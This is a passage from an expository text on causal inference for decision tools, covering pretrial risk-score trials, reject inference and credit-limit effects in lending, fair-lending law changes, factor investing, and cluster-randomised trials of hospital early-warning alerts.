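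The doubly robust test is not a fully independent check on the counterfactual model, because both assume no unmeasured confounding. Coston and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable because the data include most of what call workers use, but a worker may also react to a caller's tone of voice. If tone matters, the model and the test could be wrong in the same direction.

The second check deserves more weight because it doesn't depend on this assumption. Social workers later decide which investigated families need services and which children to remove from home. If they judge risk reasonably well, the families whose children they remove should have the highest predicted risks and the families nobody investigated the lowest. The counterfactual model's predictions followed this order, but the observational model gave more high scores to uninvestigated families than to any other group.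 If the county investigated only the half of calls that a model scored as riskiest, it would catch just over half of the cases in which a child was later removed using the observational model, and 73% using the counterfactual model. In predicting removal, the observational model had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, and the counterfactual model had an AUC of 0.62, which isn't high either.

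Both models also predict new reports, which are only a sign of possible harm to a child. Families that teachers and doctors see often will probably be reported more often. The counterfactual model corrects for the effect of past investigations, but it can't correct for differences in who gets reported.

### Equal error rates for whom?

Critics of risk scores often ask whether the scores have the same error rates for different groups. A *false positive* is someone the model flags who turns out fine, and a *false negative* is someone it misses. Coston and colleagues show that these rates can mislead when an intervention has changed the outcomes.

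They use the example of a school that offers tutoring when the girls have sports practice, so only boys can attend. Everybody who gets tutoring passes the exam. Suppose 40 of 100 boys and 40 of 100 girls would fail without help, a perfect model flags these 80, and 30 of the flagged boys get tutoring. Ninety boys then pass, including those 30. A third of the boys who passed had been flagged, compared with none of the girls who passed. An auditor who looked only at exam results would conclude that the model was biased against boys, and might ask the school to flag fewer of them, even though the model made no mistakes about who needed help.

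The "correction" can create a real disparity where there was none. In their artificial data, Coston and colleagues had two groups with the same risks, one of which was more likely to be treated. They applied a common method that adjusts a model's scores until the error rates on observed outcomes match. (These are averages based on the size of the scores. A person with the bad outcome and a score of 0.7 counts as a false negative of 0.3.)

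| | Group treated more often | Group treated less often |
|---|---|---|
| False negatives on observed outcomes, before | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| False negatives on observed outcomes, after | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| False negatives if nobody were treated, before | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| False negatives if nobody were treated, after | 0.58 | 0.64 |

After the adjustment, the model underestimated risk for the group that had received less help under past decisions. The underestimate was larger than before the adjustment and larger than for the other group.

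Coston and colleagues also prove when equality on observed outcomes carries over to the outcomes without treatment. Some terms have to cancel exactly, and there is rarely any reason to expect this. The simplest case is when people with the same underlying risk are equally likely to get the intervention in both groups, and the intervention works equally well for both. Research on child protection and criminal justice suggests that the first condition often fails for race. The proofs hold even if there are unmeasured confounders, but an auditor still has to assume there are none to estimate the rates without treatment.

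In Allegheny County, the counterfactual model looked poorly calibrated by race when tested on observed outcomes, because agencies had investigated Black families more often, which lowered their recorded risk. In the doubly robust test, it was well calibrated for both Black and white families. The observational model underestimated risk for both groups.

### Giving judges a score at random

A good prediction helps only if people make better decisions with it, and researchers can test that in a trial that leaves the decisions to people. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, and the judge received the PSA scores and a recommendation of cash bail or release on a signature only in even-numbered cases. The judge had a police affidavit in every case, and sometimes heard from lawyers about the defendant's job and family. Imai, Jiang and colleagues reported interim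 results for 1,891 people, counting only each person's first case.

| | Judge alone (943 cases) | Judge with score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Decision agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The score made the judge agree with the recommendation more often, but it hardly changed how many people got bail or what they did afterwards. The researchers found only suggestive evidence that the judge became more lenient with women and stricter with men whose scores were high.

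Average outcomes could stay the same even if decisions about individuals improved. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts two kinds of mistake: releasing someone who then offends, and demanding bail from someone who would not have offended without it. The records don't identify the people in the second group, but the trial can show whether the score made that group larger or smaller.

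Because the clerk's numbering was as good as random, the share of defendants who would commit no new crime if released should be about the same in both groups. Each of these people was either released on a signature or given bail. Defendants who were released on a signature and committed no new crime made up 52.4% of the judge-alone group and 53.1% of the group with the score, so unnecessary bail must have been about 0.7 points rarer with the score. Releases followed by a new crime were about one point rarer, at 21.3% with the score and 22.4% without it. Together, that is just under two fewer mistakes per 100 cases, with a simple 95% interval from about nine fewer to six more. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also adjusted for defendants' characteristics, found no significant improvement for any of the outcomes.

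This method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision, which could be false if judges told defendants their scores. It also defines a mistake only by what would happen if the defendant were released without bail, so an arrest while out on bail doesn't count against the decision to demand bail.

No one in the trial was subject to the score alone, but the data still put limits on how its decisions would have compared with the judge's. In the judge-alone group, the judge released 195 people for whom the recommendation was bail, and demanded bail from 89 for whom it was release. We know from the records whether each of the 195 committed a violent crime. If 20 did, following the recommendation would have corrected 20 mistakes and made 175 new ones. We don't know how the 89 would have behaved if released, but even if all of them had been harmless, following the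 recommendation would have corrected only 89 more mistakes. In this example, the score alone would have made at least 66 more mistakes than the judge.

With the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA score alone did worse than the judge, mostly because it led to more unnecessary bail. It recommended bail in 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%. The result depends on how the two kinds of mistake are weighted: the judge was clearly better when unnecessary bail counted heavily, but the comparison was ambiguous when a release followed by a crime counted as many times worse. They also tested Llama 3, a language model that is now well out of date, and found that it did worse than the judge. It saw only the facts that go into the PSA, while the judge had the affidavit and heard from the lawyers, so the test is weak evidence of what a current model could do with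 the full file.

### Utah

The PSA trial in Utah was larger, with 9,855 cases in four counties. According to Imai, Shin and colleagues, judges there made the first decision from a file on a screen, with no hearing. The file held the charges, an affidavit from the arresting officer and, for a random half of defendants, the PSA. Judges could also search criminal records online.

Judges in Utah were much harsher than the recommendations, whereas the judge in Dane County was more lenient than them. In 52.7% of the Utah cases without the score, the judge demanded cash bail although the recommendation was release. With the score, this fell to 46.1%, and the share of defendants released without bail rose from 18.3% to 23.6%. I calculate from the published figures that about 16% of defendants without the score and 17% of those with it were arrested for a new crime within two years, a difference that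 could easily be due to chance.

The score's effect therefore depends on the judges who receive it. In a county with lenient judges, it might lead to more bail, but in Utah it led to less.

### Four types of defendant

Imai, Shin and colleagues use the Utah data to argue that a risk score is incomplete because it estimates what happens after release but not what happens if the judge demands bail. Defendants fall into four types when classified by both potential outcomes.

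| Type | Arrested again if released? | Arrested again if given bail? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Backlash | No | Yes |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |

A *triage score* would give the probability that a defendant belongs to each of the four types. The researchers haven't built one for any court, but they propose a way to take all four types into account when judging decisions.

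Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of a new arrest if released without bail. Bail would lower the first defendant's chance to 10%, perhaps because losing the deposit would hurt, but the second's only to 38%. Suppose also that bail itself does as much harm, through jail time and lost wages, as a 20-point increase in the chance of an arrest.

| | First defendant | Second defendant |
|---|---|---|
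| Cost of release | 40 | 40 |
| Cost of bail, ignoring arrests after bail | 20 | 20 |
| Cost of bail, counting arrests after bail | 10 + 20 = 30 | 38 + 20 = 58 |

A judge who looks only at the risk after release would demand bail from both. Counting arrests after bail, the judge should demand it from the first and release the second. In symbols, let p₀ be the chance of an arrest after release, p₁ the chance after bail, c the cost of bail, and k the weight given to an arrest after bail, from 0 to 1. Bail is the better choice when

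p₀ − k × p₁ > c.

When k is 0, this is a threshold on risk, which is how courts use risk scores. When k is 1, it is a threshold on the treatment effect.

Even perfect knowledge of p₀ and p₁ wouldn't reveal the first defendant's type. The figures fit a 30% chance of being preventable and a 10% chance of being hopeless, but they fit equally well a 40% chance of being preventable and a 10% chance of being a backlash case. Imai, Shin and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the value of a decision is the sum of two parts, one for what happened and one for what would have happened otherwise. The average value then depends only on p₀ and p₁. This lets them include regret, such as the regret of demanding bail from someone who would have been fine without it. But since the two parts can't interact, regret can't be limited to cases in which the decision made a difference. For example, the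 formula includes some regret when a judge releases a safe defendant, because bail would also have ended well.

The random allocation of the score doesn't identify p₁, so the researchers also have to assume no unmeasured confounding in the judges' decisions. This assumption is more believable for the Utah court than for almost any other, because there was no hearing and the researchers obtained the files that the judges read, including the affidavits, which they processed with a language model. If two nearly identical files led to different decisions, it was probably because different judges handled them. The statistical adjustment may still have missed something in the affidavits that mattered to a judge.

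The findings show how the answer changes with the values chosen. The more harm bail is assumed to do, the more often decisions made with the PSA are better than decisions made without it, because Utah's judges demanded less bail when they had the PSA. The best simple decision rule would use much less cash bail than the judges did under some values and more under others. Counting arrests after bail sometimes changed the best rule a great deal, even when the assumed harm of bail stayed the same. The trial can't determine which values are right, and the researchers leave that choice to the people who run the courts.

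### Arguments about risk scores

Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2018), in *Interventions over Predictions*, object to the purpose of risk scores more than to their accuracy or bias. They argue that if courts use machine learning only to predict who will offend, it will do little to break cycles that the justice system helps to cause. They want researchers to use it to find the causes of crime, so that courts can offer help that addresses those causes. For the second defendant above, bail is nearly useless, but a reminder before each court date or a place in a drug programme might work, and the court can't tell which from a score of 40%.

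The proposal is right about what a high score leaves out, but it requires estimating the effect of each kind of help on each kind of person, which the earlier sections showed is hard.

Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2024) argue in *Making a Murderer* that risk scores may produce reoffending as well as predict it. A high score can lead to detention, which can cost people their jobs and homes, and some then offend. The score looks accurate because a defendant rated high-risk did offend. This is the same self-fulfilling pattern as in the radiotherapy example. In Imai, Shin and colleagues' terms, people who offend because they were detained are backlash cases.

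The mechanism is plausible, but how often it happens is an empirical question. Dobbie and colleagues found that detention had no net effect on future crime, which is evidence against a large overall effect. But that result combines two opposite effects, since people can't commit crimes outside while they are in jail and seem to commit more afterwards. A score could therefore cause some of the crime it predicts without raising the total. The PSA trials found no clear increase in new crime when judges saw the score. They can't rule out harm to particular defendants, and the Dane County judge changed too few decisions for a large effect to show up.

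The best defence of risk scores is that judges would otherwise predict risk in their heads, since the law already requires them to consider the risk of release. Nobody can inspect those predictions, and Rambachan estimates that they are often systematically wrong. In Utah, the score led judges to demand less bail. If the choice is between jail and release, a prediction can be enough, as in the other umbrella cases described earlier.

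That last argument doesn't fit cash bail, because many people pay it and go home, and others leave jail when a court changes the first decision. In the Utah group without the score, 23.1% of the defendants who were given cash bail and whose recommendation was also unfavourable were arrested for a new crime within two years. Bail didn't reduce their risk to zero, and a score that predicts only behaviour after release can't show whether bail reduced that risk at all.

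The defence of risk scores is much stronger for low scores than for high ones. Like a patient at very low risk, a defendant with a low score has little to gain from any intervention, so the judge can release them without conditions. A high score shows only that an intervention might help. To choose between bail, supervision, reminders and jail, the judge needs to know the effect of each, and neither trial compared them.

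## Lending and investment decisions

A lender can rely mostly on an ordinary predictive model to decide whether to approve an application, except for the kind of people it usually refuses. Its records don't show whether they would have repaid, just as court records don't show what jailed defendants would have done if released. Lenders also choose how much to lend and at what interest rate, and for that they need to know how each possible offer would change what the applicant does.

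### What refused applicants would have done

Suppose 100 people with the same credit score apply for a small loan. A loan officer phones all of them, approves 60 and refuses 40. Six of the approved applicants default (10%). Twelve of the refused applicants would have defaulted (30%), but the records can't show this. The lender then replaces the officer with a model trained on the records. The model has the scores but not the phone calls, so it predicts a 10% risk for everyone with this score. The lender approves the next 100 such applicants, and 18 of them default.

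A higher default rate can turn a lender's profit into a loss. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, assume an average American microloan of $375 at 17.33% interest. If a default costs the lender the whole loan, the lender makes about $21 per loan at a 10% default rate, breaks even at just under 15%, and loses about $14 at 18%.

Lenders try to correct for this with *reject inference*. The crudest version counts every refused applicant as a defaulter, which gives 46% in the example. Reweighting gives more weight to approved applicants who resemble the refused ones. Here all 100 applicants look the same in the records, so the answer stays at 10%. In *parcelling*, the lender assumes that refused applicants default at some multiple of the rate for approved applicants with the same score. Doubling the rate gives 14% and tripling it gives 18%, the right answer, but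 the records give no reason to choose three over two. The *Heckman model* estimates approval and repayment together, and checks whether applicants who were unexpectedly approved, given their records, also repay unexpectedly well. It assumes that the unexplained parts of approval and repayment follow a bell curve, and it is much more reliable when the records include something that affects approval but not repayment, such as which officer was on duty.

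All these methods face either unmeasured confounding, when loan officers use unrecorded information from phone calls, or a lack of overlap, when software rejects every applicant below a cut-off.

Kozodoi and colleagues could test the corrections because Monedo, an online lender, had approved 1,967 loans in Spain at random. Borrowers fell at least three months behind on 66% of these loans, compared with 39% of the 39,579 loans approved in the normal way. If Monedo normally approved 20% to 40% of applicants, as the researchers report, then roughly 73% to 84% of those it refused would have fallen that far behind.

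They trained a model with each correction and tested it on the random loans. The last column shows the share of loans that would be bad if the lender approved the 20% to 40% of applicants whom the model rated safest.

| Treatment of refused applicants | AUC | Bad loans among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| Count them all as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Heckman model | 0.803 | 23.8% |
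| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Kozodoi and colleagues' method | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Their own method first excludes the refused applicants who least resemble approved ones, because predictions about them would be unreliable, and those who most resemble approved ones, because they add little information. A simple model then predicts the outcomes of some of the remaining applicants. The method keeps only the most confident predictions, including more bad loans than good ones. A more powerful model learns from the enlarged data, and the cycle repeats until the results stop improving. This would avoid about 18 bad loans per 1,000 compared with ignoring refused applicants. The researchers describe the potential of reject inference as modest.

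Kozodoi and colleagues gained more from correcting the test than from correcting the model. In a simulation, a lender that tested its model only on approved applicants would have expected 1.4% of its loans to go bad, when the true figure was 21%. Their method uses the lender's old scores to draw random outcomes for the refused applicants, calculates the model's performance on everyone, and averages over many draws. On the Monedo data, the typical error in the estimated AUC was 0.123 when the test ignored refused applicants and 0.011 with this method. For the share of bad loans, the error fell from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. A doubly robust estimate of that share was off by 11.7 points, worse than ignoring refused applicants, partly because nobody had observed whether any of them would repay. Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that a lender using their test to decide how many people to approve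 would raise its profit by about 8%.

These results probably don't carry over to the officer with the phone. Monedo's approvals were fully automated, so its records contained nearly everything that had influenced them. In our example, the old scores give the 40 refused applicants the same 10% risk as the others, so random draws based on those scores would also produce 10%. Kozodoi and colleagues' test became less accurate when they simulated staff who overrode the score for reasons missing from the data, though it was still more accurate than the alternatives. When staff overrode more than about 20% of decisions, the Heckman model produced better lending decisions than the researchers' own method.

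A lender can avoid these assumptions by approving a few refused applicants at random, as Monedo did. If it refuses 4,000 people like the 40 and lends to one in ten of them, about 120 of the 400 will default, which gives an estimate of 30% with a standard error of 2.3 points. On the earlier figures, the 400 loans would cost the lender about $27,000, a small loss if the alternative is to approve thousands of people on a wrong estimate. The test also harms the roughly 120 borrowers who end up with a default on their records from a loan the lender expected to go badly.

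### Loan sizes and interest rates

A higher credit limit may make a customer more likely to default, because they can owe more, or less likely, if it gets them through a bad month. Records of past lending are a poor guide to this effect because lenders give higher limits to the people they trust. The example below uses an invented lender with 2,000 customers.

| | High limit | Missed payments | Low limit | Missed payments |
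|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 800 | 32 (4%) | 200 | 4 (2%) |
| Lower income | 200 | 30 (15%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 62 (6.2%) | 1,000 | 84 (8.4%) |

Customers with high credit limits miss fewer payments overall, but a high limit raises the risk of missed payments by two percentage points for customers with higher incomes and by five for the rest. A lender that raised everyone's limit because of the overall figures would see more missed payments.

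*The Causal Learning of Retail Delinquency*, a 2021 paper by Huang, Leung and colleagues on lending by online shops, uses income as its example of such a confounder. Huang and colleagues distinguish two effects that a lender might want to know. For new customers, the relevant effect is the average over everybody, 3.5 points in the table. For existing customers, it is the effect on people who now have a particular limit. Most customers with low limits have lower incomes, so raising their limits would raise their risk by 4.4 points. Huang and colleagues extend the doubly robust formula from two possible limits to several, and report much smaller errors than with models that predict missed payments directly. But they generated the outcomes themselves, even in tests that used a technology company's real customer records, so the study doesn't show what higher limits do to real customers.

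Loan pricing raises a similar problem. In *Can causal machine learning reveal individual bid responses of bank customers?*, Bockel-Rickermann, Verboven and colleagues (2025) studied how likely Belgian mortgage applicants were to accept a loan at a given price. Suppose a bank offers its lowest rates to applicants who mention a competitor's offer. These applicants are also the most likely to go elsewhere, so the bank's records will make low rates look ineffective at winning customers. Bockel-Rickermann and colleagues found that methods that deal with confounding can improve the estimates, especially where confounding had distorted those from ordinary machine learning.

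An interest rate can influence defaults in two ways. A high rate may put off careful borrowers and leave the lender with riskier ones, or it may make the same borrower less able or less willing to repay. Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, separated these effects in an experiment with a South African lender that mailed 58,000 loan offers to former clients. Each letter advertised a randomly chosen rate, and after a client accepted, the lender sometimes revealed a lower one, also chosen at random. Comparing clients who accepted the same advertised rate but paid different rates shows how the rate itself affects repayment. To test whether high rates attract riskier people, the study compared clients who paid the same rate but had accepted different advertised ones. The lender also promised some clients cheap future loans if they repaid on time. Karlan and Zinman found strong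 evidence that the terms changed borrowers' behaviour and weaker evidence that they changed who borrowed. They roughly estimated that 13% to 21% of defaults came from the change in behaviour.

### Comparing people on either side of a cut-off

When lenders follow a strict score cutoff, they create a natural experiment. Suppose a bank gives a $2,000 credit limit to customers who score below 700 and $5,000 to everyone else. Customers who score 699 and 700 are practically the same, so any sudden difference in their default rates must come from the limit. Comparing customers just below and just above a cutoff in this way is called *regression discontinuity*.

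| Score | Limit | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 680–689 | $2,000 | 6.4% |
| 690–699 | $2,000 | 6.2% |
| 700–709 | $5,000 | 7.5% |
| 710–719 | $5,000 | 7.3% |

On each side of the cut-off, the default rate falls by 0.2 percentage points for every ten points of score. Extending the two trends to 700 gives 6.1% from below and 7.6% from above. The extra $3,000 therefore raises the default rate by about 1.5 percentage points. Comparing everybody above 700 with everybody below would understate the effect, because people with higher scores are less likely to default to begin with.

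The method doesn't require overlap or records of every confounder, but it does require that nothing else changes at 700. If the bank also charges customers above the cut-off a lower interest rate, the 1.5 points combine the effects of the higher limit and the lower rate. Customers must also be unable to move their scores to just above the cut-off. An unusually large number of customers scoring 700 to 702 would suggest that some people, or the staff helping them, know how to reach it. The estimate applies only to people who score around 700 and can't be reliably extended to those at 550. If staff sometimes ignore the cut-off, so that the average limit jumps by only $1,500, the analyst divides the change in the outcome by that smaller jump, as in the comparison of strict and lenient judges.

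Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2018), in *Do Banks Pass Through Credit Expansions to Consumers Who Want to Borrow?*, found 743 credit-score cut-offs at which credit limits jumped, using data on 8.5 million American credit cards. Among customers with the lowest scores (660 or less), each extra dollar of credit limit raised total card and other unsecured borrowing by 59 cents after a year. Among those with scores above 740, it had no effect on total borrowing. Profits also fell faster as limits rose for customers with low scores, so banks had the least reason to raise limits for the customers who would have borrowed the most. Having hundreds of cut-offs at different scores let the researchers see how the effect varied, whereas a single cut-off would have given only one estimate.

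Many lenders cut credit limits when a customer's predicted risk rises. To justify this, they would need to estimate the effect of the cut, since some customers may miss a payment because they lost credit they relied on. Lenders can't use a risk score to tell these customers apart from those whom a lower limit keeps from falling behind.

### Reasons for refusal and advice to applicants

American lenders that refuse an application must either send the applicant the main reasons with the refusal or give them on request. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that uses a scoring system can find the reasons by comparing the applicant's points with the average for people who barely passed.

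| Characteristic | Applicant | Average of people who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 34 |
| Payment history | 33 | 35 |
| Share of card limit in use | 12 | 22 |
| Total (pass mark 90) | 75 | 91 |

The share of the card limit in use lowered the applicant's score the most, so it is the main reason for the refusal. This explains what caused the lender's decision, but not whether card use affects repayment. High card use may only be a sign that someone is short of money.

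Applicants want to know what they could change to raise their score. An applicant who owes $4,000 on a card with a $5,000 limit is using 80% of it. Either paying back $2,000 or getting the limit doubled would lower that to 40% and add the same number of points to the score, but only paying back the money would reduce the applicant's debt.

Suppose 10% of loan applicants with low card use default, compared with 25% of those with high card use. There are 100 applicants in each group, and 40 in the high-use group get their limits raised without paying anything back. They now count as low-use, but 25% of them still default. The low-use group therefore has 140 people, of whom 10 + 10 = 20 default, or 14%, while the lender's model still predicts 10%. The advice to raise their limits did improve their scores, but it left both the lender and the borrowers worse off, because a quarter of the 40 won't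 repay their loans.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2021), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that useful advice must recommend actions and use a causal model to work out their consequences. For instance, a new job raises income but also resets time with the current employer, which a list of desirable inputs would not show. The causal model would also have to include repayment to avoid the problem with the card limit. A lender could then recommend only changes that improve the score by making repayment more likely, but it would need evidence about which changes do this, and hardly any lenders have run experiments to find out.

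### Did race or sex cause the refusal?

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex, age and some other characteristics. Courts and regulators have distinguished two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone differently because of one of these characteristics, so the question is whether the same application would have succeeded if the applicant had been, say, a man. *Disparate impact* means applying a neutral rule that excludes one group more often than others without a good business reason.

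Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a gap of more than six months in their work history. This excludes 10 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, mostly women who stopped work to look after children. Changing the sex on an application would never change the decision, so there is no disparate treatment. In a causal diagram, sex influences gaps and gaps influence refusal, which makes the gap a mediator. An analyst who adjusts for gaps finds no effect of sex, and one who doesn't finds a difference of 20 percentage points. Both calculations are correct, and which one to use depends on what the law prohibits.

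Whether the rule has a good business reason is also a causal and predictive question. Perhaps men with gaps had mostly lost their jobs and default often, while women with gaps default no more than anybody else. The lender can't know this if it has always refused applicants with gaps. Selective labels therefore affect the legal defence as well as the model. They also affect comparisons of error rates between groups, which require the outcomes of people whom the lender refused. If the lender discovered that women with gaps repay, it couldn't waive the rule just for women, because that would be disparate treatment, but it could ask every applicant with a gap for the reason.

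For about fifty years, Regulation B allowed disparate-impact claims under what it called the "effects test". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) ended this with its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't recognise the effects test. The rule took effect on July 21, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). In August, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

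The legal dispute is over whether "on the basis of" refers only to a lender's motives. The CFPB points out that the act does not mention the effects of lenders' practices, unlike the employment and housing laws under which the Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims. Opponents reply that the Court used "on the basis of" when it described disparate impact in an employment case, and that a Senate committee wrote in 1976 that it expected courts to look at effects. One federal appeals court has directly held that the act allows these claims, but the Supreme Court has never decided the question.

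The CFPB worries that lenders afraid of disparate-impact claims will take race and sex into account when they design their policies. Many of the roughly 64,500 people and organisations who commented, most of them opposed to the change, argued that intent is very hard to prove, particularly when a model makes the decision. That seems right for the lender in the example, where nobody intended to discriminate and a test for different treatment would find nothing, however weak the link between women's work gaps and default. Supporters of the change note that a lender who deliberately picks a proxy for race or sex still breaks the law.

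The Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and some state laws still allow disparate-impact claims after the change. Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) describes one in the federal court for the District of Columbia. The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the other in Massachusetts on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

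Rouzer's announcement supports the case with figures from 2023, when lenders refused mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants regardless of credit score, income, loan size and other factors. This comparison could overstate how differently lenders treated the two groups if lenders also saw information that the analysts didn't, such as savings. It could understate the total effect of race if past discrimination had already lowered some applicants' credit scores, because adjusting for the score removes that part of the effect. Sending lenders identical enquiries under different names avoids the first problem, but it measures how staff react to a name, so it can't detect a neutral rule that shuts out one group.

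### Bank guidance on models

In April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They warn that even a sound and accurate model can carry "high model risk if it is misapplied or misused". They advise banks to begin with a clear statement of a model's purpose and to consider extra analysis before using it for anything else. Using a model of default risk to set credit limits would be one such new use.

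The regulators also recommend comparing a model's output with real outcomes, which a bank can do only for loans it has made.

Under *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the OCC, which supervises national banks, banks won't face criticism for not following the guidance. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI and AI agents, on which the regulators plan to ask for comments. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

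### Factor investing

Some investors buy shares with a characteristic that has gone with high returns in the past, such as a low price relative to the value of the company's assets. Researchers look for these characteristics, called *factors*, by regressing returns on several characteristics at once. López de Prado (2023) argues in *Causal Factor Investing* that investors treat the regression coefficients as causal, while the researchers seldom state any causal assumptions. Researchers also tend to keep whichever extra variables make the model fit best. This leads them to adjust for colliders, which are variables that depend on both the factor and the return, because including them usually improves the fit a great deal.

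Suppose there are 100 cheap shares and 100 expensive ones. Over a year, 60 of the cheap shares and 40 of the expensive ones beat the market. During the year, analysts upgrade some of the shares, and are more likely to upgrade those that are cheap or have been rising.

| | Cheap shares | Beat the market | Expensive shares | Beat the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded | 77 | 57 (74%) | 23 | 20 (87%) |
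| Not upgraded | 23 | 3 (13%) | 77 | 20 (26%) |
| All | 100 | 60 (60%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |

A model that uses only price correctly predicts whether a share will beat the market for 120 of the 200 shares. Adding analyst upgrades raises this to 154, so a researcher who compares the two models by fit will choose the second. In that model, expensive shares are 13 percentage points more likely to beat the market, whether or not analysts upgraded them. But an investor who bought expensive shares because of this result would beat the market with only 40% of them, compared with 60% for cheap shares.

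One reply is that investors need only predictions, because buying a few shares doesn't change their returns, just as taking an umbrella doesn't change the weather. This is largely correct. An investor can't know in January which shares analysts will upgrade in June, so a model limited to what investors knew when they bought would avoid the mistake in the example. If the upgrades had come before the purchase, and the table still held, the investor should use the whole model and buy upgraded shares, starting with the expensive ones. The criticism still applies to investors who take one factor's coefficient from a larger model and buy on that factor alone. A fund large enough to move prices also needs to know the effect of its own trades.

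Others defend the factors on their record. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, found that most published factors could be replicated and that they also worked in data from 93 countries. This is good evidence against the suspicion that researchers found the factors by trying thousands of variables until some succeeded by chance. It is less helpful for deciding whether a factor will keep working, because past returns can be the same whatever causes them. If cheap shares earn more because they do terribly in recessions, the extra return compensates investors for a risk and will probably last. If they earn more because investors overlook dull companies, the extra return may shrink once enough funds start buying them.

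A practical weakness of the causal approach is that somebody has to draw the diagram. Share prices influence companies' decisions and those decisions influence share prices, but ordinary causal diagrams can't contain such loops. Two researchers with different diagrams may adjust for different variables and recommend opposite trades, and no trial can settle the matter because researchers can't randomise how cheap a company is. The diagrams would at least show other investors where the two disagree. A regression chosen for its fit leaves its causal assumptions unstated, so an investor may discover a mistake in them only by losing money.

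## Trials and monitoring of a tool in use

Introducing a prediction tool is itself an intervention. For it to have an effect, the tool has to reach the person who decides, that person has to decide differently because of it, someone has to carry out the new decision, and the new action has to change the outcome.

In the example of the two hundred patients, doctors gave the drug to 80 of the 100 severe patients, and 48 of the 100 died. Suppose the hospital installs a tool that correctly recommends the drug for all 100. Of the 20 who would otherwise go without, the alert reaches the doctor in time for 16, the doctor changes the plan for 10, and 8 take the drug. The drug lowers each patient's risk of death by 15 percentage points, so the tool prevents 1.2 deaths per 100 severe patients, compared with three if all 20 had taken the drug.

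An accurate tool may also change little if staff were already doing well. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a Thai trial of a sepsis alert with an AUC of 0.93. The share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46.

### Randomising wards instead of patients

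A trial can measure the combined effect of these steps by giving the tool to some professionals and not to others. The trials of the Public Safety Assessment randomised individual cases. That is harder on a hospital ward, where a doctor who has seen the tool's warnings about one patient may start looking for the same signs in the next. Researchers therefore often randomise whole wards, hospitals or clinicians in a *cluster randomised trial*.

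Patients on the same ward share staff and habits, so each one adds less information than a patient chosen independently. The required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients per ward and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between wards. A trial that randomised individual patients would need about 4,300 in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 48% to 45%. With 200 patients per ward and a ρ of only 0.01, the factor is about three, so each arm needs 13,000 patients on 65 wards. With 1,000 patients per ward, each arm still needs 48 wards. If the tool lowered deaths only to 46.8%, as in the example, each arm would need about 27,000 patients even before multiplying by this factor.

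*Spillover* occurs when the tool also affects people in the comparison group. If rotating staff carry a quarter of the tool's benefit to wards without it, the measured difference shrinks by a quarter, and the trial needs about 1.8 times as many patients.

### Two alerts for patients who are getting worse

Nurses who worry about a patient tend to check on them more often and write more notes. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) tested a tool that detects this pattern and marks each patient green, yellow or red on the list that doctors and nurses see when they log in. They randomised 74 units in four hospitals in the northeastern United States.

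| | Units with the tool | Units without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 |
| Deaths counted | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) |

After adjustment, the hazard ratio was 0.64 (interval 0.53 to 0.78) for death and 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) for unplanned transfer to intensive care. This is consistent with doctors learning of the nurses' worries earlier and moving patients to intensive care in time. NEJM Journal Watch estimates that one death was prevented for every 250 patients.

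The figure of one in 250 is probably too optimistic. By chance, 12 of the 21 intensive care units were in the group without the tool, which raised that group's raw death rate. The adjusted ratio allows for this, but that figure doesn't. The analysis also stopped following patients at their first bad event, so if a patient went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there a week later, it didn't count the death. Judging by the adjusted ratios, the tool led to about 100 extra transfers and 100 fewer counted deaths. If a quarter of the extra transferred patients later died, a quarter of the apparent benefit would disappear. A correction to the trial also reduced the tool's estimated effect on the length of hospital stays, changing the ratio from 0.91 to 0.96, according to Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*.

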